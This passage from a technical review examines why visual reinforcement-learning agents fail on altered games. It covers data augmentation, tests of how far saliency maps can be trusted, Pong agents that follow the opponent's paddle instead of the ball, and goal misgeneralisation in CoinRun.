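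So the new scenery moved the encoder's output along the same directions that had varied with the character's position and the terrain in training, rather than adding a separate signal that the rest of the network could disregard. This could plausibly disrupt performance, because the part of the network that chooses actions receives familiar kinds of numbers with the wrong values. That explanation also fits *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Wan and Li, 2024), which argues from theory and from tests on simulated robots that the most important way to shrink the gap is to keep the encoder's output for the altered picture close to its output for the original.

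### Data augmentation as a remedy

If agents fail because they have seen too little visual variety, the obvious remedy is to add more. Data augmentation does this by randomly cropping, shifting or recolouring the training pictures without changing the game. Several well-known methods apply it in different ways. RAD uses the altered frames in ordinary training. DrQ averages its estimates of future reward over several shifted copies of a frame. CURL trains the encoder to give similar outputs for different crops of the same frame. According to *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026), SVEA alters the frames when the network estimates future reward but not when it computes the targets for those estimates.

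Cherepanov and colleagues tried these methods on eight of the hardest KAGE-Bench pairs. A version of RAD that covers part of each frame with a random colour improved results on seven of them. Success rose from 0.06 to 0.34 with the seven lookalike shapes, from 0.04 to 0.23 with four added lights, and only from 0.01 to 0.03 with a reversed colour wheel. On the pair where the background changes from black to noise, average reward rose from −1,979 to −304. On the eighth pair, where the platforms change from cyan to red, the augmentation reduced success from 0.32 to 0.04. Perhaps the random coloured patches taught the agents to treat only cyan as solid ground, but nobody has tested this.

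The other methods did not learn the game. RAD with random cropping and resizing, CURL, DrQ and SVEA all had a success rate of about 0.01 even in the training setting. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that cropping and shifting destroyed information the agent needed. Timing a jump requires the exact positions of the character and the ledge on the screen, and some crops removed the character entirely.

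This explanation is convincing for RAD, because the same algorithm learned with coloured patches and failed with crops. It is less convincing for CURL, DrQ and SVEA, which also use a different family of training algorithm and ran on separate code through an adapter. Running those three without augmentation would show whether cropping was the cause.

Cropping does help on some tasks. In Stone and colleagues' robot tasks, adding it to a standard algorithm raised the average score in plain scenes from 265 to 836. But an augmentation trains the network to ignore whatever it alters, and position on the screen matters in a game of precise jumps. Whoever picks the augmentation therefore has to know in advance which features are irrelevant to the task.

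The right image augmentation can help a lot. Grigsby and Qi trained agents to swing a ball into a cup. A new floor cut the score from 935 to 147 for agents trained with cropping alone, but only from 949 to 933 for agents also trained with random colour filters. To see why, they drew the same game state with hundreds of different floors and found that the encoder's output varied much less in the agents trained with colour filters. But when the floor, background, colours, camera and lighting all changed together, those agents' score fell to 411.

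More variety helps only up to a point. Stone and colleagues trained agents on growing numbers of background videos, and performance on new videos improved at first and then levelled off, while performance on the training videos got worse. De Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Sliding Puzzles Gym*, used puzzles made from images and report that with a larger pool of images, every algorithm they tested did worse on both familiar and new ones. Elaborate methods for learning representations often did worse there than simple augmentation. *DeGuV* (2025) notes that augmentation also makes training more complex and that the agent needs more experience to learn the same task.

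Recent methods therefore modify the encoder's output as well as the picture. Zelezetsky and colleagues add random noise to that output during training, along the principal components that visual changes tend to disturb. On Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, their method beat RAD on four of five games without changing the images.

*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) builds on TD-MPC2, which learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. It overlays other images on half of the training pictures and trains the system to predict the same future from them as from a nearly clean picture. Under seven kinds of visual change absent from training, VIGOR averaged 778 on simulated robot control, compared with 599 for TD-MPC2 and 726 for SVEA. On a harder set of robot-arm tasks, it averaged 132, compared with 40 for TD-MPC2 and 83 for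 SVEA. Other kinds of alteration worked well in place of the overlay, but strongly altering every training picture instead of half gave only 48% of VIGOR's performance on the control tasks.

All of these methods can make a policy less sensitive to scenery, whether the policy relied on the scenery or was only disrupted by it. They do much less to reduce reliance on correlated objects. In Pong, the opponent's paddle still follows the ball after the game is recoloured, so an agent that relies on the paddle's position instead of the ball's can continue to do so under any colour scheme.

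## What can saliency maps show about what a policy relies on?

Saliency maps, like the ones that highlighted the timer in Sonic, are a more direct way than scores on a changed game to find out which parts of the picture a policy uses. But a bright patch on a map can have several explanations, and researchers have often accepted one without testing it.

### Making a map by blurring

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur one small patch of the frame at a time and measure how much the network's output changes. They start by making a blurred copy $B$ of the current frame $I_t$. Then they pick a pixel $(i,j)$ and mix the blurred copy into the original around it:

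$$I'_t = I_t + M_{ij} \odot (B - I_t).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask $M_{ij}$ is largest at the chosen pixel and fades out over the several pixels around it, so the rest of the frame stays sharp.

Next they run the network on both versions and compare its logits, $\pi_u$, which are the raw scores it converts into action probabilities. The saliency of the pixel is

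$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2,$$

where $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the latest frame altered. They repeat this for every fifth pixel across and down, which takes 256 altered copies of an 80 × 80 frame, and enlarge the results into a heat map. The same procedure applied to the network's estimate of future reward gives a second map.

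Blurring a ball mostly makes its position less certain. Covering the patch with a grey square would be simpler, but the network might react to the square's own edges and colour.

The formula can assign high saliency to a change that has no effect on the action probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose an agent with three actions has logits of 2, 1 and 0. Blurring the ball changes them to 1, 2 and 0, which swaps the probabilities of the two most likely actions and gives a saliency of 1. Blurring the score display raises all three logits by 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged but gives a saliency of 1.5, so the score display would look more important than the ball.

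The agents in these experiments also had a memory, and the method blurs only the latest frame. If the memory already encodes where the ball is heading from earlier frames, blurring the ball may barely change the output.

### The planted hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether their saliency maps could expose a shortcut by adding "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, one for each action. For the "overfit" agents, the hints marked the action that a strong expert agent was most likely to choose, while for the "control" agents they had random values. Both groups learned by copying the expert's choices, not by collecting reward, so the overfit agents could read the expert's likely choice from the hints, but the control agents had to use the game itself.

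After 3 million frames of training, all the agents scored at or above the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the overfit agents from the others by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, and the overfit agents' maps highlighted the hint pixels.

The maps also helped 31 students compare two Breakout agents. After watching plain video, 48% thought the overfit agent had the more robust strategy and 35% chose the control agent. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 26% chose the overfit agent and 58% chose the control agent. About two-thirds now said the overfit agent mainly used the hint pixels. Some of the change might come from seeing the videos a second time, but that wouldn't explain why so many students named the right cue.

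The other maps in the paper had no planted cue to check against. In the racing game Enduro, a weak agent's map highlighted distant mountains in the background instead of a nearby car, and Greydanus and colleagues presumed that the agent was navigating by the mountains. The map alone doesn't establish this. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only for the planted cue.

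### Testing what people read into the maps

At the time, researchers rarely tested their interpretations of saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that cited saliency maps as evidence. Only three of these claims had any further experimental support. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

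Atrey and colleagues made such claims testable by rewriting them in a fixed form: a certain object is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which produces a certain behaviour. They then altered the hidden game state in custom copies of Breakout and Amidar and checked whether the saliency changed as the claim implied. They tried three ways of making maps, including the blurring method.

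Their Breakout test concerned a well-known strategy in which the agent clears a narrow tunnel through the bricks and sends the ball up behind the wall. Tunnels are often bright on saliency maps, so people had inferred that agents aim at them. If so, a tunnel should stay equally bright when the whole pattern of bricks moves sideways. Instead, it became brighter when the bricks moved right and dimmer when they moved left. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks didn't restore the original saliency pattern.

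On saliency maps of Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. This could mean that the agent used the score to guide its route. To test this, the researchers froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals, or replaced it at intervals with random numbers. The score's saliency varied over time much as it did in normal play, but the agent's reward changed by different amounts, and the erratic scores clearly reduced it. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27.

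The last claim was that Amidar agents attend to nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached. But moving the enemies closer or further away had no detectable effect on their saliency, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. That seems right, although their tests are evidence against interpretations of the maps more than against the maps themselves. The Breakout agent may have learned to use tunnels in only one part of the wall, in which case the map was accurate and the general claim about tunnels was wrong. The test can't settle this because it compared maps with other maps, not with where the agent sent the ball. In Amidar, the map correctly showed that the score affected the network, but not how. Since the agent had never seen the score change at random,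 randomizing it could have hurt performance by disrupting the network, even if the agent didn't rely on the score.

### Scenery mistaken for coins and saws

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined a PPO agent trained on randomly generated levels of CoinRun. Its saliency maps attribute the network's value estimate to activations in a hidden layer instead of to pixels. In CoinRun, that value is roughly the network's estimated probability of reaching the coin.

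Write $a$ for the hidden layer's activations and $F$ for the part of the network that turns them into the value estimate. The method, called integrated gradients, gives each activation a share of the estimate:

$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients raises all of a layer's activations together from zero to their actual values, $a$, and adds up the effect of each one along the way. These effects sum to $F(a)-F(0)$, the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with the layer's activations set to zero.

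The gradual increase matters when an activation has saturated. Suppose an activation raises the estimate one for one until it reaches 1, then has no further effect, and its current value is 3. The ordinary gradient at 3 is zero, so the activation would look irrelevant. The integral is 1/3, because the gradient is 1 for the first third of the increase and zero afterward. Multiplying the integral by 3 gives the correct contribution of 1.

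The researchers then grouped the layer's 32 channels into a few recurring patterns and labelled each by looking at the image patches that activated it most. The patterns included coins, buzzsaws and enemies. Coins usually raised the value estimate and hazards usually lowered it.

To find mistakes, Hilton and colleagues searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the network had predicted. At one moment, the network's estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because it responded to a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background as if it were a coin. At another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the network responded to the agent's own grey-blue character, crouching against a mottled background, as if it were a buzzsaw. Both errors lasted a single step and didn't affect the agent's play. The agent failed about one level in 200, and the failures that Hilton and colleagues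 describe had other causes, such as an enemy passing in front of a buzzsaw and hiding it.

They also checked their labels by intervening on the network. After they removed the buzzsaw pattern from the input to the next layer, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to other hazards hardly changed. This result is much stronger evidence than a map because it shows that the pattern affects what the agent does. But when they left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent lost 32.20% of levels to them. The edited network must therefore have had other ways to detect buzzsaws that the maps did not show.

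### Readable maps and varied levels

The patterns were easy to label only when the agent had trained on many levels. Hilton and colleagues trained two agents for each number of training levels, and two researchers judged what share of each agent's features made sense. The table shows the average results.

| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels | Features judged interpretable |
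|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% |

When the network was trained on 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that it had memorised how long was left. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects. Hilton and colleagues propose that features become interpretable when the training levels are varied enough, because the network needs features that generalise only then. They call this idea "highly unproven".

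Part of the relationship between the number of training levels and interpretability comes from the scoring. The researchers marked a feature down if it responded to background objects, since those shouldn't matter, so a network that relied on the background automatically scored as less interpretable. They could also sometimes guess the number of levels from how smooth the value estimate was. Even so, saliency maps are hardest to read for agents trained on few levels, which are the most likely to have learned shortcuts.

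### How faithful are the maps?

A saliency map is faithful if the pixels it marks are the ones that drive the output. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) tested the faithfulness of five methods on DQN agents in four games. They first replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, a layer at a time, starting with the output layer, which should change a faithful map a great deal. Maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' formula, which measures the effect of perturbing the image on all the outputs, changed little when the output layer was randomized. They changed much more when Huber and colleagues measured only the effect on the chosen action.

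They then hid the whole frame and uncovered the pixels in order of saliency, to see how quickly the network's output recovered. No method did well on every version of this test. Methods that made their maps by painting patches black did best when the test also hid pixels in black, but did poorly when it used random noise. In two games, when the test used noise, a random ordering beat every method in the main comparison at recovering the preference for the chosen action. Some adjusted versions of the methods later beat the random ordering.

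The results also help explain why saliency maps so often highlight the score display. A DQN's outputs reflect both how well the game is going and which action is best. In Pac-Man, the score is a good guide to how well the game is going but is unnecessary for choosing an action. Most of the methods frequently highlighted it, but SARFA, which looks for effects specific to the chosen action, did not highlight it in any of the maps the researchers examined. A highlighted score is therefore weak evidence that the score influences the agent's moves.

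More recent work has linked saliency maps to behaviour. Beylier and colleagues tracked the total saliency on each object during training. In Breakout, the bricks ended up with about 60% of the saliency in DQN and its variant QR-DQN, but about 20% in PPO and the related algorithm A2C. Recolouring the bricks made DQN and QR-DQN fail almost completely at some points in training, but had little effect on PPO and A2C. Recolouring the score and the wall, which had little saliency, affected none of the four.

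In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, agents' saliency maps still showed some saliency on the useless ball. When agents could reach only one of the two balls, they sometimes went for the useless one. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change the agents' preferences. The main differences between agents also appeared with three other ways of making maps, so saliency totals can predict which changes will hurt an agent. However, the brick test can't distinguish reliance from disruption, because the new colours are unfamiliar to the agent as well as uninformative.

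People still draw the wrong conclusions from maps of single frames. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants tried to identify which of four goals an agent was pursuing, such as eating dots, surviving or losing a life. With SARFA maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. SARFA best captured the choice of action in Huber and colleagues' tests, so a map can be fairly faithful about a single move and still mislead people about the agent's goal.

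An input's effect in a single frame is also an imperfect guide to its effect on the whole task. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) studied robot policies that act on images and instructions. It removed the parts of the input that each method ranked highest, ran the task again from the same starting point and measured the loss of success. Ranking parts by their immediate effect on the action scored 0.670, while ranking them by replaying the task with parts missing scored 0.810. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for Atari agents, but the same problem should arise there, because an input can have a large effect on one action without affecting whether the agent wins.

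Saliency maps are also often checked against what people attend to. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a study that compared agents' maps with where human players looked and found that the two grew more alike during training. This similarity makes the maps more plausible, but it doesn't test whether they show what the network relies on, because a network may use different features than a person does.

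The field lacks a complex system whose workings are fully known, against which researchers could check whether a saliency map is right. Maier and colleagues have rebuilt the Atari console in a form that allows gradient-based methods to run on it, and it reproduces 64 games exactly. In their first demonstration, the joystick in Space Invaders moves the player's cannon, but the ordinary gradient from joystick to screen is zero because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number. A map based on that gradient would wrongly show the joystick as having no effect. As of mid-2026, they had not ranked mapping methods or applied the system to a trained agent, so researchers still had no known answers against which to check maps of game-playing networks.

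### The same pixels can support different rules

Even a perfectly faithful saliency map would show only where in the image the network gets its information, not what it computes from that information. Suppose one policy bases its move on $u - v$ and another on $u + v$, where $u$ and $v$ are the heights of two objects. Changing either height changes both quantities by the same amount, apart from the sign, and the saliency formula squares the change. The two policies can therefore have identical maps but make different moves. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for distances and speeds, which are hard to assign to any one object.

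A coin highlighted in a CoinRun saliency map is similarly ambiguous, because the network might treat the coin as the goal or as a sign that the end of the level is near. Hilton and colleagues note that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so if the value estimate should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The maps would differ, but the estimates would be the same in every ordinary level. These possibilities can be distinguished only by moving the coin, as in the experiment described earlier.

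Dark patches in a saliency map can mislead too. If a network's output is the larger of two signals, and both equal 1, then blurring either one alone leaves the output at 1. Neither signal looks important, although removing both would change the output. Shortcuts can be hidden in this way because a spurious feature often duplicates information that the network can also get from the relevant object.

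The hint pixels avoided these difficulties because they were in a separate strip from the game's objects and carried only one piece of information. Maps of Pong agents are much easier to misread because the opponent's paddle is both a real part of the game and a possible substitute for the ball.

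## Do Pong agents follow the ball or the opponent's paddle?

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found in 2024 that Pong agents can use the opponent's paddle as a substitute for the ball. They discovered this by reading a policy instead of a saliency map. They trained an agent on a list of named objects and the distances between them, then converted its network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow. The agent played well, with an average score of 17.2, compared with 16.4 for a pixel-based PPO agent. But when the researchers traced one example position through the tree, they saw that the agent chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

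In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle moves down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so it follows the ball with a small delay. An agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle will therefore usually line up with the ball too.

### How closely the paddle tracks the ball

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues had an agent play random moves for 100,000 frames and recorded the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. Pearson's correlation between the two positions, which measures how closely they fit a straight line, was 99.6%. Spearman's, which does the same for their ranks, was 99.5%. Kendall's was 96.4%, which means that in about 98% of pairs of recorded frames, the frame with the higher ball also had the higher paddle.

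A correlation of 0.996 sounds nearly perfect, but what matters to the agent is the error in pixels. If the ball's vertical position has standard deviation $\sigma$, the best straight-line prediction from the paddle's position has a typical error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2} = \sigma\sqrt{1-0.996^2} \approx 0.09\,\sigma.$$

So estimating the ball's vertical position from the paddle's leaves a typical error of about 9% of the ball's standard deviation, $\sigma$. Vertical positions in Pong span 156 pixels, from 34 to 190. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, $\sigma$ is 156/√12 ≈ 45 pixels, and the typical error is 4 pixels. The error would be only 7 pixels even with the largest possible $\sigma$, which would require the ball to spend half its time at the very top and half at the very bottom.

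The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it reaches 8 pixels either side of its centre. With a typical error of 4 pixels, an agent that ignored the ball and followed the opponent's paddle would still be in line with the ball about 95% of the time, if the errors follow a bell curve. This estimate is rough because the correlation is averaged over whole rallies of random play. The opponent probably lags furthest behind the ball when it moves steeply, and a good player produces more steep shots than a random one.

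The correlation also misled a program with access to the console's memory. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches for equations linking the bytes of memory to one another. It correctly identified the ball's speed, but it also produced an equation in which the opponent's paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed. The two speeds match in the vast majority of frames, and that equation is simpler than the real rule. The paper suggests letting the tool change the ball's speed and check whether the opponent's movement changes directly as a result.

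### Why use the paddle when the ball is there?

The ball is the better guide, so it's not obvious why an agent would prefer the paddle. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues point out that the ball flickers on the screen, which could make the paddle more reliable. This is a good explanation for a pixel-based agent, but it's less convincing for the agent with the readable policy, which got its object positions from software that reads the console's memory. Flicker would affect that agent only if the software also dropped the ball from its list of objects whenever the game didn't draw it.

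In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) instead explain why agents follow the opponent's paddle by citing Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks favour the easiest feature to extract. This could well be right for agents trained on images, where the paddle is much bigger than the ball. But agents trained on lists of coordinates learn the same shortcut, even though the ball's height and the paddle's height are one number each.

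### Hiding the opponent and freezing it

The correlation shows that an agent could use the paddle, but not that it does. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues therefore tested their trained agents on two modified versions of Pong. In *NoEnemy*, the opponent is invisible but plays as usual. In *LazyEnemy*, the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits the ball back.

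LazyEnemy breaks the correlation between the ball's position and the opponent's when the agent has to return the ball. Suppose the ball leaves the opponent's paddle at position 60 and reaches the agent's side at position 130. In normal Pong, the opponent follows the ball to about 130, so an agent that copies the opponent returns the ball. In LazyEnemy, the opponent stays at 60, so the same agent misses by 70 pixels. An agent that watches the ball should still return it.

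Pong's source code isn't openly available, so Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) make this change in *HackAtari* by overwriting the console's memory as the game runs. The console keeps the opponent's position in bytes 21 and 50. Changing byte 21 moves the paddle, but changing byte 50 has no effect because the game ignores the new value and overwrites it at the next step. Their program compares the ball's position in successive steps to find its direction. While the ball is heading for the agent, the program resets the opponent to the position it had when it hit the ball.

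### How far the scores fell

On NoEnemy, the pixel-based PPO agents and the unguided concept agents (which kept all their concepts) fell to about the level of random play. Several DQN agents did about as badly.

The PPO agents in *HackAtari* fell from 16.0 to −12.6 on LazyEnemy, roughly the difference between winning 21–5 and losing 21–8. Random play scored −20.1 on LazyEnemy, while people averaged −13.7 on normal Pong and −12.2 on LazyEnemy. PPO agents trained on LazyEnemy from the start averaged 18.1, so a pixel-based network can play well without the opponent's paddle as a guide. The flicker may make agents less likely to rely on the ball, but they can still use it.

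How far scores fall on LazyEnemy varies between studies, even when they all use PPO. Blüml and colleagues trained pixel-based PPO agents to a perfect score of 21, but these agents averaged −4.4 on LazyEnemy, with an interval from −11 to 0. The PPO agents in *HackAtari* lost by more.

Agents given a list of coordinates did worst in Blüml and colleagues' tests. Their scores dropped from 21 to −21 on LazyEnemy and to −20.9 when the opponent was hidden. Scores fell less for agents that saw images with everything except the objects masked out. So giving an agent a list of objects doesn't stop it from relying on the wrong one. As Dillies and colleagues point out, the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle are just as correlated in a list as they are on the screen.

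### An earlier sighting

Neuwirth and Riley (2021) had already suspected the shortcut in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, although Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues describe it as previously unknown. Neuwirth and Riley were building an exhibit that the public could play Pong against, and wrote their own version of the game with two computer opponents. One always tracked the ball, like the Atari opponent. The other tracked the ball only when it was approaching and moved up and down at random when it was going away.

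Agents trained against the constant tracker often reached 21 points after about 6,000 rounds of training. When Neuwirth and Riley then had them play the part-time tracker or a person, they did no better than random. Agents trained against the part-time tracker never scored more than 15 points, even after 10,000 rounds. The researchers suggested that agents were using the constant tracker's paddle as an extra indicator of where the ball was.

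Neuwirth and Riley reasoned that a more visible ball might have the same effect, so they increased its diameter from 2 pixels to 6. The resulting agent outperformed their other agents and could compete with people. This fits the idea that agents follow the opponent's paddle because the ball is hard to see. But a bigger ball is also easier to hit, and they didn't test the two effects separately. Their network was also much simpler than the usual Atari one, with a single hidden layer of 200 units in the basic version, so their result supports the later finding but isn't a repeat of it.

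### Maps that looked reassuring

Before these tests, saliency maps had given little cause for concern. They highlighted the ball and both paddles for the PPO and DQN agents, as you'd expect from a player that tracks the ball and tries to send it past the opponent. *HackAtari* says such maps lure people into thinking that the agent has understood the game.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues conclude that their results call into question both the faithfulness of the maps and their level of detail. The second criticism is better supported. The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle, which did affect the agents' play, but they couldn't show whether the agents used it to aim their shots or to work out where the ball was. The ball's brightness in the maps is also compatible with a shortcut, because the ball could affect a DQN's estimate of future reward even if it had little influence on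 where the agent moved its own paddle.

Greydanus and colleagues got quite different maps from the same game, using an agent that beat the computer opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little apart from the agent's own paddle, and "not even the ball". The map centred on the ball only after the agent had played a winning shot. They attributed this to Pong being so predictable that the agent hardly needed to check each frame. Their method may also have contributed, since it can miss what an agent remembers from earlier frames.

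*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a similar method and found that a Pong agent constantly attended to the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle. The paper treats both as unnecessary for winning, because the opponent follows the same fixed rule whatever the score. These maps come from different agents, so they don't contradict one another, but nobody could have used them to predict which agents would fail on LazyEnemy.

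### Reliance, disruption or aiming?

NoEnemy is a visual shift, so the loss must come from how the agent responds to the missing paddle. But the agent always saw that paddle during rallies in training. Hiding it may have removed the agent's source of information about the ball, or the unfamiliar picture may have disrupted its output, as the purple background did in KAGE-Bench. Dillies and colleagues show a PPO agent that chooses the right move in normal Pong but goes down and misses the ball when the opponent is hidden. This establishes that the paddle affects the move, but it can't show whether the agent's mistake followed the paddle, because a hidden paddle gives the agent no position to follow.

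LazyEnemy is the cleaner test because it uses only familiar objects, and the frozen paddle still gives a position the agent could follow. But it can't entirely rule out that unfamiliar input disrupts the agent. The positions of the ball and the paddle almost always matched in training, so any test that separates them shows the network combinations it has rarely or never seen.

LazyEnemy also changes how the opponent behaves, but if anything this should make the game easier, since the opponent may be far from the ball when the agent hits it back. Agents trained on LazyEnemy did at least as well as those trained and tested on normal Pong. People also scored slightly higher on LazyEnemy, though they lost so heavily in both versions that this is weak evidence. It's therefore unlikely that agents did badly because the game had become harder.

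A more serious alternative is that the agent uses the opponent's paddle to aim. To hit a shot that is likely to beat the opponent, the player has to meet the ball with the outer 3 pixels at either end of its paddle. A policy could use the ball to get into position and the opponent's paddle to decide which end to use. Freezing the opponent would then disrupt its aim, and this close to the end of the paddle, an error of a few pixels can make it miss the ball. Such an agent would lose points on LazyEnemy even though it was following the ball.

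Aiming may not explain most of the loss, because the opponent is so predictable that an agent can beat it without knowing where it is. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, misleading parts of the picture were hidden from an agent during training, and it learned to place the ball in the corners, where the opponent couldn't reach it. Agents that never observed the opponent also played well in experiments by Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues. These results show that agents don't need the opponent's position to aim, but the pixel-based agents may still have been using it.

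The decision tree is strong evidence that the unguided concept agent follows the opponent's paddle, because it shows the agent comparing the heights of the two paddles. The scores leave some doubt about the pixel-based agents, and how far they miss the ball would be better evidence. An agent that aims badly should miss by a few pixels, while one that copies the opponent should end up near the frozen paddle's height, often tens of pixels from the ball.

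An agent that only copied the opponent's paddle would still catch any ball that came back at about the height it left, so the points that PPO agents still win on LazyEnemy don't show that they partly follow the ball. It is plausible that they use both, though. In the earlier driving example, the best rule in training combined the road and the hills, and training likewise rewards a Pong network for combining the ball and the paddle.

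*JAXtari* (2026), a new version of the Atari games that is easier to modify, includes two options that could help separate these explanations. One shifts the opponent's paddle sideways. If the opponent still follows the ball up and down, the picture looks unfamiliar but the paddle's height is as good a guide to the ball's height as before. An agent that copes with this shift but fails on LazyEnemy probably isn't failing just because the picture looks unfamiliar. An agent that fails on both could still be relying on the paddle, since its network may recognise the paddle only in the usual place. The other option makes the opponent move at random. An agent that uses the opponent's paddle to find the ball should then follow that paddle even when the ball is somewhere else.

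## How common are such shortcuts in other video games?

Pong could be a special case because its opponent follows such a simple rule, so researchers have changed dozens of other games to see whether trained agents fail there too. The agents often do, but many of the failures aren't shortcuts in the sense used here, and few involve the background.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case is the platform game CoinRun, which predates the Pong result. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test agents on levels they had not trained on. The character starts at the far left and has 1,000 steps to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills it, and the only reward comes from the coin. The program can generate as many levels as researchers want.

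In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents on levels like these, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the changed game but uses them to pursue a different goal. If moving the coin had simply disrupted the network, the character should have died or got stuck more often, so its safe runs to the end are good evidence that the agents relied on the layout. Further tests suggested that they had learned to move right rather than to look for the wall at the end.

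An agent that ignores the coin will still collect it quite often, because the coin may lie in its path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This is surprising because the agent had little incentive to change. If an agent that runs to the end picks up 59% of randomly placed coins, it loses 41% of the reward on those levels, which is about 0.8% of its total reward.

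A small amount of variation didn't work as well in their maze game, where a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This is compatible with the coin result, because the corner is still a fairly good guide to cheese that is always near it, whereas the end of the level is a poor guide to a coin that can be anywhere.

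Other agents in the study confused one object with another. Agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. In a game where keys open chests and only chests give reward, agents trained with few keys and many chests learned to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, they routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests.

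None of this shows how common the problem is. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) collects further examples but acknowledges that many were constructed deliberately and so provide little evidence of how often the failure occurs in practice. The maze has the same limitation because the researchers fixed the cheese in the corner themselves.

### Making Atari games easier

Atari games give better evidence of how common these shortcuts are, because their designers made them for human players rather than to mislead neural networks. In 2025, Delfosse and colleagues tested six pixel-based algorithms on 32 variants of 17 games. The variants came from HackAtari, the software behind LazyEnemy, and are among more than 224 that it offers. The algorithms were DQN, three algorithms derived from it (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. All the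 agents trained on 200 million frames of the original games and not on the variants. Most of the variants are meant to be as easy as the original or easier, so that added difficulty can't explain a lower score.

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and earns a point for each crossing. One variant stops all the cars, which makes crossing trivial for a person. The DQN, C51 and i-DQN agents, which had scored between 27 and 33, all fell to zero, while IMPALA went from 33 to 35. But in another variant, which stops the cars at the edge, IMPALA scored only 11, while PPO rose from 31 to 39. The agents' failures depended on where the cars stopped, so it's hard to attribute them to one mistaken rule such as "wait until the car has passed".

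In Space Invaders, the player shoots at descending aliens from behind protective shields. Two variants move the shields right, by one pixel or by three. The original screen is 160 pixels wide and is normally shrunk to 84 for the network, so a one-pixel shift moves the shields by only about half a pixel in the network's input. DQN's score still fell from 4,173 to 1,314, although PPO's rose slightly.

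Delfosse and colleagues measure such changes relative to random play:

$$\text{performance change} = \frac{(M_{\text{mod}} - R_{\text{mod}}) - (M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}|}.$$

Here $M$ is the agent's score and $R$ is the score of random play, each on the modified or original game. Random play scored 138 on the original Space Invaders and 118 with the shields moved by one pixel, so DQN's change was

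$$\frac{(1{,}314-118)-(4{,}173-138)}{4{,}173-138} \approx -70\%.$$

A value of −100% means that the agent is no better than random play on the modified game.

The table shows some of the results for PPO, IMPALA and people. Each cell gives the score on the original game followed by the score on the variant.

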